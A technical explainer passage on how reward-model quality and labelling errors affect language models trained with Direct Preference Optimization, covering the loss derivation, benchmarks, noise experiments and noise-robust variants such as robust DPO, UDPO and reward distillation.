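# How the quality of a reward model affects policies trained with Direct Preference Optimization

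## What is Direct Preference Optimization, and where does a reward model enter it?

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on comparisons between responses. Each training example, called a preference pair, consists of a prompt, a better response (the chosen response) and a worse one (the rejected response). Training raises the model's probability of producing the chosen response relative to the rejected one, measuring change against a frozen copy of the starting model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the procedure that helped turn pretrained models into chat assistants such as ChatGPT.

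RLHF has more components than DPO. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on good example answers. They then collect human comparisons of responses and use them to train a reward model, a second network that gives each response to a prompt a single score meant to track human preference. Finally, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, traditionally Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), adjusts the language model so that its responses earn high scores. A poor reward model can spoil this last stage. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) presents DPO as a way to avoid this problem, because DPO trains directly on the comparisons.

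In practice, however, people often use a reward model to choose which response in each pair to label as better. It also follows from DPO's mathematics that the trained language model defines a reward itself. The question of whether a more accurate reward model yields a better language model therefore still matters for DPO, and the answer depends on which of these two reward models is meant.

### Preferences, rewards and the KL penalty

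The language model being trained is called the policy. Given a prompt x, it assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible response y. The reference policy, π_ref, is the starting model, which stays fixed during training. The labeller is the person, reward model or prompted language model that decides which response in a pair is better.

RLHF and DPO share an assumption about how labellers choose. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, gives every response a hidden reward r(x, y) and ties the probability of a preference to the difference between two rewards:

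$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A difference of 1 gives the response with the higher reward about a 73% chance, and a difference of 3 about 95%. The probability depends only on this difference, called the margin, so adding the same amount to both rewards leaves it unchanged. The model also allows for labellers sometimes picking the response with the lower reward. Developers fit a reward model by finding the parameters that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising −log σ(margin) over the training pairs.

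The next stage of RLHF looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(y|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's responses. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, measured by the KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence. This is the average of log(π/π_ref) over responses that the policy produces. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows as the policy gives more probability to responses that the reference policy would rarely produce. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues say the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and prevents it from collapsing onto a handful of high-scoring answers.

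### Deriving the DPO loss

DPO starts from the same objective and solves it on paper. Dividing by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation of the average of log(π/π_ref) − r/β. Moving the reward inside the logarithm then turns the whole expression, for each prompt, into a KL divergence between π and one particular distribution, minus a term that does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions coincide. The best policy is therefore that distribution:

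$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The optimal policy's probability for each response is the response's reference probability multiplied by an exponential of its reward, then divided by the normaliser Z(x). Z(x) is the sum of these products, before division, over all possible responses, so the probabilities add up to one.

Earlier work already contained this formula, but nobody can sum over every possible text, so it was hard to use. The step that makes DPO possible is to solve the formula for the reward:

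$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The intractable term, β log Z(x), depends on the prompt alone, so it is the same for both responses in a pair. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and the normaliser cancels. What remains gives the probability of a preference in terms of two language models and nothing else. Putting the policy under training, π_θ, in place of π*, and choosing its parameters to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible, gives the DPO loss, in which y_w is the chosen response and y_l the rejected one:

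$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)\right]$$

This is the loss for fitting a reward model, with a new expression in place of the reward. It trains the policy directly by supervised learning, without reinforcement learning or sampling from the policy during training. The loss has no separate KL term; as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes, the constraint enters through the reference model.

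In theory, the substitution loses no generality. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two reward functions produce the same preferences and the same optimal policy if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt, and that every set of such equivalent reward functions includes one of the form β log(π/π_ref). The result assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the policy can represent any distribution. A finite set of preference pairs and a real network don't guarantee either condition.

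### One pair, worked through

Suppose β = 0.1 and, partway through training, the policy is 1.5 times as likely as the reference policy to produce the chosen response and half as likely to produce the rejected one. The chosen response then has a reward of 0.1 × ln 1.5, or about 0.041, and the rejected response has a reward of 0.1 × ln 0.5, or about −0.069. The margin between them is about 0.110. Since σ(0.110) is about 0.527, the loss on this pair is −ln 0.527, or about 0.64.

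The policy and reference are identical when training begins, so both ratios equal 1, the margin is zero and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. A threefold shift in the relative odds of the two responses therefore changes the loss only a little. Interpreted as a Bradley-Terry model, the policy then assigns the labelled preference a probability of 53%.

Each gradient step raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, scaling both changes by β × σ(−margin), here 0.1 × 0.473. This weight approaches zero when the margin is large in favour of the chosen response, and β when it is large in favour of the rejected one. Rafailov and colleagues report that training without this weighting could make the language model degenerate.

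When β is small, fitting even a single yes-or-no label confidently requires a large change in the policy. To give the label a probability of 90%, the margin must reach ln 9, about 2.2. At β = 0.1, the probability ratio for the chosen response must then be about 3.5 billion times the ratio for the rejected one. The probability of a response is a product over all its tokens (the word-pieces that a model generates one at a time), often hundreds of them, so modest changes per token can produce a factor this large.

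### Three things called a reward model

The phrase "reward model" has three meanings in work on DPO. One is an external labeller, a separate network that scores responses before training to determine which are labelled chosen and which rejected. Developers usually build it from a language model by adding one layer that outputs the score. The DPO loss uses only the resulting order, not the scores themselves.

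A DPO policy defines an implicit reward, β log(π_θ/π_ref), which is the score used in the worked example above. This is why the original DPO paper is subtitled "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model". Anyone who has both the policy and its reference model can use this reward to rank responses. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) tested DPO models this way alongside conventional reward models. A policy that ranks responses accurately does not necessarily generate good ones. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found little or no correlation between a DPO policy's implicit-reward accuracy and its win rate.

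A gold reward is the score an experimenter treats as the truth when judging the finished policy. It may come from people, a stronger reward model or a prompted model such as GPT-4. An experiment about labelling errors needs a gold reward that differs from the labeller, because otherwise there would be no errors to observe.

In one experiment in the original DPO paper, the task was to continue film reviews in a positive tone, and the same sentiment classifier ranked the preference pairs and supplied the true reward at evaluation. Because the labels were correct by construction, DPO's good result shows how well it learns from a perfect signal, but not how it would perform with an imperfect one.

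Outside that controlled test, the original method used no external reward model. In its basic recipe, developers sample two responses per prompt from the reference policy, ask people which they prefer, and train on the answers. For their larger experiments, Rafailov and colleagues reused existing human comparisons of Reddit post summaries and a collection of 170,000 dialogues from the AI company Anthropic. Label quality therefore depended on people, who often disagree. Lambert and colleagues cite ceilings of 60 to 70% on the accuracy that any reward model can reach on older test sets of this kind, because the annotators disagreed with one another. Labels also become less reliable as the two responses come closer in quality. In the DPO paper's human study, two people agreed on 65% of comparisons between summaries from the DPO policy and from PPO at its best setting, but on 87% when both summaries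 came from PPO, one of them at a deliberately poor setting.

### How a reward model labels the pairs

Collecting human votes on every new batch of responses is slow and expensive, so developers now commonly use a reward model to compare responses instead. They sample several responses to each prompt, often from the model they are about to train (such samples are called on-policy data), and the reward model scores each one. For each prompt, a high-scoring response becomes the chosen one and a low-scoring response the rejected one, and DPO trains on the resulting pairs. In offline DPO, developers do this once, before training, while in online DPO they keep sampling and labelling new pairs as the policy changes. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin et al., 2025) lists online methods of this kind and the filtering of training data among the established uses of reward models.

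Suppose a reward model scores four responses to one prompt at 2.4, 1.9, 0.2 and −0.7, and the highest and lowest form the preference pair. Under the Bradley-Terry model, their gap of 3.1 corresponds to a predicted chance of about 96% that a labeller would agree with the order. If the best and worst responses had scored 2.4 and 2.3, the predicted chance would be 52%. Standard DPO receives the same label in both cases. An early newsletter essay, Interconnects' *Why reward models are key for alignment*, counts this as a weakness because DPO reduces each pair to one good and one bad response, whereas reinforcement learning can use the gradations of a numerical score. The essay offers no experiment, but the loss of information is clear from the formula.

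This pipeline brings back the reward model, which DPO was meant to do without, but in a smaller role. The reward model ranks responses before the policy trains on them, whereas in PPO it guides each update. Human judgement reaches the policy indirectly, because comparisons by people (or another language model) train the reward model, whose comparisons then train the policy. This lets developers cheaply label new responses from their own model, which no existing human dataset contains.

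### Measuring the quality of a reward model

Researchers usually grade a reward model by its pairwise accuracy, the share of test pairs in which it gives the better response the higher score. Random guessing scores 50%. RewardBench, the first widely used test of this accuracy, pairs a verified better answer with a verified worse one, such as working code and the same code with a bug, or a refusal and a harmful reply. Its main categories are chat, harder chat with trick questions, safety and reasoning. Older sets of human preferences count towards the total at half weight because Lambert and colleagues considered them noisy.

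RewardBench 2 is harder. The reward model has to pick one right answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%, and the 1,865 prompts come mostly from real users and had not appeared in earlier benchmarks. Five of its six domains are factuality, precise instruction following, maths, safety and focus (whether an answer stays on topic). The sixth, ties, contains questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A good reward model must score every correct answer above every wrong one, without large gaps between the correct ones. The best reward model in the results Malik and colleagues published in mid-2025 averaged 84.1% overall but only 66.3% on precise instruction following.

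Scores on the two benchmarks are not directly comparable. If a reward model ranked a right answer above a wrong one 90% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would rank a right answer first among four only 73% of the time. A drop in score from one benchmark to the other therefore reflects the format as well as the difficulty of the questions. Except in the ties domain, both benchmarks measure only the order of the reward model's scores, not the size of the gaps between them.

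### Measuring the quality of a policy

Human votes are the most direct measure of a policy. On Chatbot Arena (now called Arena), a user sends one instruction to two anonymous models and picks the better reply. The site converts the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, applied here to whole language models. The Iranian agency Mehr News reported in *رتبه بندی مدلهای هوش مصنوعی* (2026) that the text ranking of 21 August 2026 covered 394 models and more than 7.9 million votes. The top three models scored 1508, 1504 and 1502 points. On the usual Elo scale, the six-point lead of first place over third corresponds to winning about 51% of comparisons.

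Votes also have weaknesses. *Popular AI benchmark LMArena allegedly favors large providers, study claims* (The Decoder, May 2025) describes an analysis by researchers at Cohere Labs, Princeton and MIT. They found that a developer could gain around 100 points by privately testing ten nearly identical variants and publishing only the best. LMArena's operators disputed the claims.

Live voting is also impractical for checking every training run, so most experiments replace the voters with a judge model. In AlpacaEval, the model under test and a fixed baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, both answer 805 instructions. A judge built on GPT-4 Turbo then estimates the probability that the tested model's answer is better, and the average of these estimates is the win rate. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed that length easily distorts this rate. The baseline model's own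 win rate was 22.9% when it was told to be concise and 64.3% when it was asked for as much detail as possible. The paper's correction uses a regression to separate the effects of the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction on each estimate, and then sets the length effect to zero. This narrowed the range to 41.9–51.6% and raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98.

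Arena-Hard-Auto is designed to distinguish similar models. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) filtered 200,000 Chatbot Arena prompts down to 500 demanding ones. A judge model compares each answer with a baseline model's answer on a five-point scale, then repeats the comparison with the order reversed. The benchmark separated 87.4% of model pairs with confidence, compared with 22.6% for MT-Bench, an older judged test. Across 20 leading models, its rank correlation with Chatbot Arena was 0.93, compared with 0.92 for length-controlled AlpacaEval. Dubois and colleagues obtained 0.98 for length-controlled AlpacaEval on a different set of 38 models, so the correlation depends partly on which models are compared.

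Rafailov and colleagues found that GPT-4, used as a judge of summaries, agreed with human voters about as often as the voters agreed with each other, but under a simple prompt it favoured longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. A prompt that also mentioned conciseness raised GPT-4's estimate of the DPO policy's win rate from 47% to 54%, closer to the human figure of 58%. Such biases matter in research on labelling because the labeller and the judge may share them. If a reward model used as the labeller favours long answers, DPO will train the policy to write them, and a judge model with the same bias will rate the policy as improved when human readers would not.

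Tasks with checkable answers avoid this problem, because the share of maths problems that a policy solves, or of its programs that pass their tests, does not depend on anyone's taste. These scores do not measure tone, clarity or the handling of requests with no single right answer, which preference training is also meant to improve.

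## How do labelling errors reach the policy, and can the loss correct them?

An error in a reward model's scores affects DPO only if it changes which response in a pair becomes the chosen one.

### From a wrong score to a wrong gradient

Random errors in a reward model's scores produce wrong labels mostly on pairs of responses whose true rewards are close. If the true rewards differ by 1 point, the label is wrong only when the errors favour the worse response by more than 1 point. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, simulated an imperfect reward model by adding independent, normally distributed errors to true scores. On summaries of Reddit posts, errors with a standard deviation of 1.55 made 20% of all labels wrong. At that level, the chance of a wrong label is about 48% for responses 0.1 points apart, 32%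 for responses 1 point apart and 9% for responses 3 points apart.

DPO uses only the order of the reward model's scores, so doubling every score, cubing it or applying any other increasing function leaves the trained policy unchanged. However, reversing the order of two nearly equal responses produces a training signal as strong as reversing the order of an excellent response and a terrible one.

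At the start of training, correct and wrong labels have the same weight in the gradient, β × 0.5, so one wrong label cancels one correct label on the same pair. As the policy learns to prefer the better response, wrong labels come to outweigh correct ones. If correct labels on similar pairs have produced a margin of 2.2 in favour of the better response, another correct label has a weight of β × 0.1, while a wrong one has β × 0.9. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, identify this as a reason DPO overfits mislabelled pairs.

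### Random flips shrink the margin

Suppose people would prefer response A to response B 90% of the time, and that 20% of labels flip at random, whatever the responses contain. Response A then wins in 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of the recorded labels. In general, if the true preference is p and the flip rate is ε, the observed preference is

$$p_{\mathrm{obs}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p)$$

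The DPO loss is lowest when the policy's predicted preference equals the observed one. If the true preference for response A over B is 90% and 20% of labels are flipped at random, the observed preference is 74%. The optimal margin therefore falls from ln(0.9/0.1), about 2.20, to ln(0.74/0.26), about 1.05. It stays positive, as it does for any flip rate below 50%. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy raises the odds of A over B by a factor of about 35,000 relative to the reference policy, compared with 3.5 billion without flips.

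Flipped labels shrink large margins the most. With 20% of labels flipped, no response can be preferred more than 80% of the time, so no margin can exceed ln 4, about 1.39. True margins of 2.2 and 4.6 become 1.05 and 1.35, which removes most of the difference between a good response and an excellent one.

Flips also make the data less informative. In the example, the observed preference is 24 points from an even split instead of 40. *Provably Robust DPO* (Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) shows that a version of DPO corrected for flips needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs as ordinary DPO with clean labels. That is 2.8 times as many at a 20% flip rate, 25 times at 40% and 100 times at 45%. The proof assumes a simplified policy, whose log-probabilities depend linearly on fixed features of the text, and a starting model whose responses vary enough to cover those features.

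These calculations assume many labels for each pair, or for many pairs so similar that the policy treats them alike. Real datasets usually contain one label per pair. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) analyses an extreme case in which no response appears in more than one pair and the model has a separate parameter for every response. The recorded preference for each pair is then 100%, and the DPO loss keeps falling as the margin grows towards infinity. Raising β slows this growth but doesn't stop it. The rejected response's probability falls to zero, while the chosen response's probability only has to stay above zero. The policy can therefore minimise the loss while moving nearly all its probability to text absent from the training data.

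Real networks share parameters between pairs, so their behaviour lies between the two cases. Correct labels on similar pairs can outweigh a wrong one, but a large model that trains for long enough can still memorise the wrong label.

### Systematic errors reverse the margin

A reward model with fixed weights gives the same pair the same label every time. Its mistakes behave like random flips only if they are scattered among many similar pairs that it labels correctly. If it misjudges a whole kind of pair, there are no correct labels on similar pairs to outweigh the mistakes.

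Two labellers can both be right on 80% of pairs and still produce different policies. Suppose labeller 1 makes its mistakes at random, while labeller 2 always prefers the longer answer, which is the better one in 80% of pairs. Under labeller 1, every optimal margin shrinks but keeps its sign, and more data brings the policy closer to the correct ranking. Under labeller 2, the policy learns correct margins for 80% of the pairs and reversed margins for the rest. More data from labeller 2 makes the policy more confident in the reversed ranking, because the rule "longer is better" fits every label.

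Training a reward model on human comparisons can also change the kind of errors in the labels. If people make random mistakes, a reward model trained on many comparisons can average them out and become more accurate than the labels it learned from. The remaining errors are more likely to follow a pattern, such as a preference the annotators shared or a feature of the text that happened to be more common in the responses they chose. Experiments that flip labels at random are therefore an imperfect guide to the effects of a reward model's labelling errors.

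### Experiments with noisy labels

Wrong labels are common. In earlier work collected by Gao and colleagues, reward models disagreed with the reference labels on 21 to 37% of pairs, and crowd workers on 19 to 37%. To measure the effect of wrong labels, Gao and colleagues ran DPO with controlled amounts of label noise on two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and answering as a helpful assistant. The policy was T5-Large, which has 770 million parameters, and a reward model with 11 billion parameters supplied the gold reward. For each prompt, the researchers sampled eight responses from the policy's starting model and grouped them at random into four pairs.

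They then corrupted the gold labels in three ways. Random noise flipped each label with a fixed probability. Stochastic noise drew each label from a Bradley-Terry model whose temperature controlled how unpredictable the choices were. Gaussian noise added the independent scoring errors described above. They used the same gold reward to measure how often the trained policy's response beat one from the starting model.

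When fewer than 30% of labels were wrong, raising that share by 10 percentage points lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. This fits the calculation above, in which the amount of data required rises steeply as the share of wrong labels nears 50%. The trained policy still beat its starting model more than half the time with 45% of labels wrong, but with completely random labels it won less than half the time, so training had made it worse.

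The three kinds of noise did about equal damage at equal rates, and Gao and colleagues conclude that the rate matters more than the type. That conclusion can't extend to systematic errors, because under all three kinds of noise the better response in every pair is still more likely to win, so the optimal margin never changes sign. Stochastic noise, for instance, divides every true margin by the temperature, which in theory has the same effect as a larger β.

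Stronger regularisation did not help. Raising either β or dropout (which switches off random parts of the network during training) had little effect or made the results worse. Discarding pairs with a small gold margin helped against stochastic and Gaussian noise, but this requires the true scores, which are not available in practice.

Wang and colleagues repeated the test with newer models and real human labels. They flipped none, 20% or 40% of the labels in Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons and in the Reddit summary comparisons, then measured win rates over the starting model using GPT-5 as the judge. For Llama-3.2-3B trained with standard DPO, the win rate fell from 85.4% to 80.4% and 69.8% on the Anthropic data, and from 72.2% to 64.6% and 56.1% on the summaries. The original labels already contained errors. If a quarter of them were wrong, the added flips would raise the total to 35%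 and 45%, so all these results may lie in the range where Gao and colleagues found substantial losses.

Cleaning a dataset tests the same relationship in the other direction. *Elephant in the Room* (Liu, Yi et al., 2024) used GPT-4 to choose the better response in each pair four times for HH-RLHF, Anthropic's full collection of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. GPT-4's choice matched the human label at least three times for 51,714 of the 76,256 training pairs and differed at least three times for 20,938 (27%). The cleaned dataset keeps both groups and omits the other 3,604 pairs. GPT-4's choices were evenly split on most of these; the rest had toxic chosen responses, identical responses or an empty response.

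Cleaning the data before DPO raised the average scores of both models tested, Pythia-2.8B and LLaMA-7B, by 0.3 to 0.8 points across the test sets. The scores came from Starling-34B, a separate reward model, and have no natural unit. On the mixed test set, for example, the Pythia policy's score rose from −10.1 to −9.4. The comparison includes no human evaluation of the DPO policies.

The description of the cleaning also doesn't specify whether DPO trained on GPT-4's order or the original order for the 20,938 disputed pairs. If DPO used GPT-4's order, the experiment mainly compared two labellers. If it used the original order, the whole gain came from removing fewer than 5% of the pairs. Either way, the result supports the view that data quality matters, but it doesn't show how much correcting each label helps.

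### Label smoothing and flip correction

If labels flip at a known rate, the loss can take this into account. Write m for the policy's margin in favour of the response labelled as chosen. Standard DPO minimises −log σ(m). Label smoothing, which Eric Mitchell, a co-author of the original DPO paper, proposed for DPO in 2023, mixes in the loss for the opposite label:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{smooth}}(m) = -(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(m) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-m)$$

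Label smoothing prevents a single label from driving the margin to infinity. With an assumed label error rate of ε = 0.2, the loss on one labelled pair is lowest when the policy gives the label a probability of 80%, which corresponds to a margin of 1.39. If the margin exceeds this value, the gradient update reduces it.

Smoothing adds to the shrinkage caused by flips rather than undoing it. In the running example, 74% of the recorded labels favour the better response. Smoothing lowers the target to 0.8 × 0.74 + 0.2 × 0.26, or about 64%, so the optimal margin falls further, from 1.05 to 0.59.

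Ray Chowdhury and colleagues instead subtract the loss for the opposite label:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{robust}}(m) = \frac{-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(m) + \varepsilon\log\sigma(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

With ε = 0.2, each pair contributes 1.33 times the loss for its recorded label minus 0.33 times the loss for the opposite label. The true label therefore gets a weight of 1.33 in the 80% of cases where the recorded label is right and −0.33 in the other 20%, for an average of 0.8 × 1.33 − 0.2 × 0.33 = 1. The false label's average weight is 0. Averaged over many flips, the loss therefore equals the DPO loss on clean labels, and its optimal margin in the example returns to 2.20.

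The table compares the optimal margins for this example, with the flip rate set correctly to 20%. The last row shows a third loss, unbiased DPO (UDPO), which Wang and colleagues introduced.

| Loss | Many labels, 74% for the better response | One label only |
|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | 1.05 | Infinite |
| Label smoothing | 0.59 | 1.39 |
| Robust DPO | 2.20 | Infinite |
| UDPO | 2.20 | Infinite |

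The last column shows a weakness of flip correction. Robust DPO adds ε/(1 − 2ε) to the weight that standard DPO gives each pair in the gradient. At a 20% flip rate, this adds 0.33 no matter how well the policy already fits the pair. The extra weight moves the policy faster in the right direction on average, but also in the wrong direction on each mislabelled pair. The method therefore relies on averaging over similar pairs, and its theoretical guarantee assumes that the policy's parameters stay within fixed limits.

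Ray Chowdhury and colleagues first tested robust DPO on film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the gold reward. They kept only pairs with a clear difference in sentiment, used 10,000 of them for training and flipped 40% of the labels. After 1,000 steps on the flipped labels, GPT-2 Large had an average reward of 0.88 with standard DPO, 0.83 with label smoothing and 0.99 with robust DPO. Standard DPO also reached 0.99 when the labels were clean. The labels were flipped in exactly the way the correction assumes.

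They also trained on Anthropic's dialogues without adding noise. Because the flip rate was unknown, they tried values from 0.1 to 0.4 and settled on 0.1. With GPT-4 as the judge, robust DPO improved Llama-2-7B's win rate against the dataset's chosen responses by 51.2% over the starting model. Standard DPO improved it by 45.8% and label smoothing by 39.2%. Robust DPO's advantage over standard DPO appeared with natural labels, but it was much smaller than one might expect from the film-review test.

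### A loss that gives less weight to doubtful labels

Robust DPO gives its greatest weight to pairs that the policy ranks firmly against the label, and those pairs are the likeliest to be mislabelled. The UDPO loss of Wang and colleagues handles them differently. Apart from a constant, which has no effect on training, it equals

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{UDPO}}(m) = -\log\big[(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(m) + \varepsilon\,\sigma(-m)\big]$$

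The expression in brackets is the probability of the recorded label when flips are possible. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues considered the same likelihood but did not use it because its average over flips differs from the clean DPO loss. With enough data and the right flip rate, though, it has the same optimal margin as the clean loss.

Suppose ε = 0.2 and the policy has a margin of 4 against the recorded label. Leaving out the common factor β, the pair's weight in the gradient is 0.98 under standard DPO, 1.32 under robust DPO and 0.05 under UDPO. Under UDPO, a label that strongly contradicts what the policy has learned from other pairs therefore has almost no effect, even if the label is correct. This protection against labelling errors depends on the policy having already learned mostly correct rankings.

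The next table gives the percentage win rates over the starting model for Llama-3.2-3B. It also includes two other losses from the comparison. Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) pulls every margin towards a fixed finite target, and Dr. DPO, from 2025, is designed to tolerate unreliable pairs.

| Loss | Anthropic, no added flips | 20% | 40% | Summaries, no added flips | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
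| Standard DPO | 85.4 | 80.4 | 69.8 | 72.2 | 64.6 | 56.1 |
| Label smoothing | 85.3 | 80.2 | 70.9 | 69.6 | 61.0 | 57.0 |
| IPO | 85.6 | 89.3 | 80.0 | 86.5 | 80.3 | 69.3 |
| Dr. DPO | 88.2 | 88.2 | 81.6 | 86.8 | 84.3 | 82.9 |
| Robust DPO | 88.0 | 89.3 | 84.4 | 85.9 | 83.5 | 77.3 |
| UDPO | 90.8 | 90.4 | 85.6 | 86.3 | 85.3 | 77.2 |

UDPO's average win rate was about 15 points above that of standard DPO, but flip correction can't explain the whole gap, because IPO, which doesn't model flips, scored 14 points higher than standard DPO on the summaries before anyone added noise. Standard DPO probably had another problem on this dataset, such as margins that grew too large. The fall in each row is a fairer measure of resistance to flips. From no added flips to 40%, standard DPO lost about 16 points on each dataset, while robust DPO lost 4 and 9 and UDPO lost 5 and 9. By this measure, robust DPO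 and UDPO performed about equally well, and Dr. DPO did better than both on the summaries. Label smoothing didn't help consistently, which agrees with the calculation above.

On UltraFeedback, a more varied dataset, UDPO reached 74.3% with Llama-3.1-8B and no added flips. Robust DPO reached 72.1% and standard DPO 65.4%.

All of these corrections require a flip rate, which nobody knows for a real dataset. Wang and colleagues prove that UDPO still works if the chosen rate is too high, but their proof assumes that one response in every pair is certainly better, so that the ideal margin is infinite. When preferences are less certain, an overestimate makes the margin too large. In the running example, setting the flip rate to 30% instead of 20% means that the loss can fit a recorded preference of at most 70%. The actual figure is 74%, so the margin grows without limit instead of settling at 2.20.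 Robust DPO has the same problem. Setting the rate too low, at 10%, is safer for both losses and gives a margin of 1.39, which is still better than the uncorrected 1.05.

### Why flip correction leaves systematic bias in place

Suppose a reward model mislabels 20% of pairs overall but 80% of the pairs in which a short correct answer competes with a long wrong one. If people would choose the short answer 90% of the time, it wins in only 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 26% of the labels, and standard DPO learns a margin of −1.05 for it. Robust DPO with the flip rate set to 20% estimates the true preference for the short answer as 10%, because flipping 20% of the labels would turn 10% into 26%. It therefore learns a margin of −2.20, which favours the wrong answer about twice as strongly.

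A developer can't detect the mistake from the labels alone. A recorded preference of 26% could come from a true preference of 10% with 20% of labels flipped, or from a true preference of 90% with 80% flipped. To tell which, the developer needs outside evidence, such as human checks on that kind of pair, and with that evidence could simply relabel the pairs.

Wang and colleagues extend their theory to flip rates that vary from pair to pair, such as those of a labeller that is less reliable on difficult questions. But the rate must stay below 50% for every pair. A reward model that consistently scores the wrong kind of answer higher breaks this condition on the pairs that most need correction.

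### Training on score differences instead of labels

Another approach is to keep the information that labelling discards. Reward-model distillation, which Fisch and colleagues study, trains the policy to reproduce the difference between the two scores. Write Δ for the reward model's score for one response minus its score for the other, and m for the policy's implicit margin between the same two responses. The loss is the average squared gap between them:

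$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{distill}} = \mathbb{E}\big[(\Delta - m)^2\big]$$

If the reward model scores two responses at 2.4 and −0.7, the target for the policy's margin is 3.1. If it scores them at 2.4 and 2.3, the target is 0.1, and the loss penalises any larger margin. An error on a close pair therefore does little harm, because putting two nearly equal responses in the wrong order sets a target only slightly on the wrong side of zero. In DPO, a single wrong label sets no finite target, so the loss keeps pushing the margin in the wrong direction.

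Fisch and colleagues prove that minimising this loss gives the same policy as the usual RLHF objective with the same reward model. The proof assumes finite scores and training pairs that cover every possible prompt and response, which a real dataset can only approximate, but it doesn't assume that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. The pairs need no preference labels, and developers can compute all the scores once before training, so the process remains almost as simple as DPO.

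Distillation depends on the size of the scores as well as their order. Doubling every score leaves standard DPO unchanged, but in distillation it doubles every target margin, which has the same effect as halving β. If a reward model ranks responses correctly but scales the gaps between their scores badly, it still labels pairs well for DPO, but its scores are poor targets for distillation unless developers adjust β.

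Distillation also copies confident mistakes. If the reward model scores a long wrong answer 3 points above a short correct one, the policy learns a margin of 3 in the wrong direction. To reduce this risk, Fisch and colleagues propose a pessimistic version that uses several reward models and aims for a policy that improves on the reference policy even according to the least favourable of them. In practice, the loss trains the policy to match whichever reward model is closest to its current margins, and adds a penalty, KL(π_ref‖π_θ), for giving low probability to responses that the reference policy would produce.

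They tested these methods on Reddit summaries with an artificial link between length and quality. They first relabelled the dataset with a reward model, which also served as the gold reward. Clearly longer summaries won 61% of the time in the full relabelled dataset. They then drew training sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary won from 20% to 80% of the time. For each set, they trained a reward model and distilled a policy from it. For the version with several reward models, they trained five, each on a different subset, in which the longer summary won 20%, 40%, 50%, 60% or 80% of the time.

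Distillation, especially in its pessimistic forms, performed significantly better than DPO and IPO when the training data were biased, and about as well when they were unbiased. However, the bias came from the choice of pairs, and every label agreed with the gold reward. The result therefore shows that distillation can resist a misleading pattern in correctly labelled data, which is easier to overcome than consistently wrong labels. The experimenters also knew which bias to guard against, so they made the five reward models differ on length. Pessimism needs at least one reward model that is close to the truth, and no model will be if they all share an unnoticed bias.

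## Do better reward models, used as labellers, produce better DPO policies?

The most direct test is to train and compare several policies that differ only in which reward model labelled their training pairs. These experiments show that the choice of labeller can determine whether DPO improves a policy at all. They also show that a reward model's measured accuracy only loosely predicts how well it works as a labeller.

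### Nine labellers in one pipeline

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) ran this test with nine reward models and had people judge the policies. They wanted to know which easy-to-run measurements of a reward model predict the quality of the policy trained with it, and they published the measurements as a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE).

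Every policy started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter chat model from Meta. The researchers collected 8,000 prompts, of which 7,000 came from users of Chatbot Arena, 500 from MMLU-Pro (a multiple-choice test of general knowledge) and 500 from MATH (a set of maths problems). The starting model answered each prompt 16 times, with varying degrees of randomness, and all nine reward models scored the same 128,000 responses.

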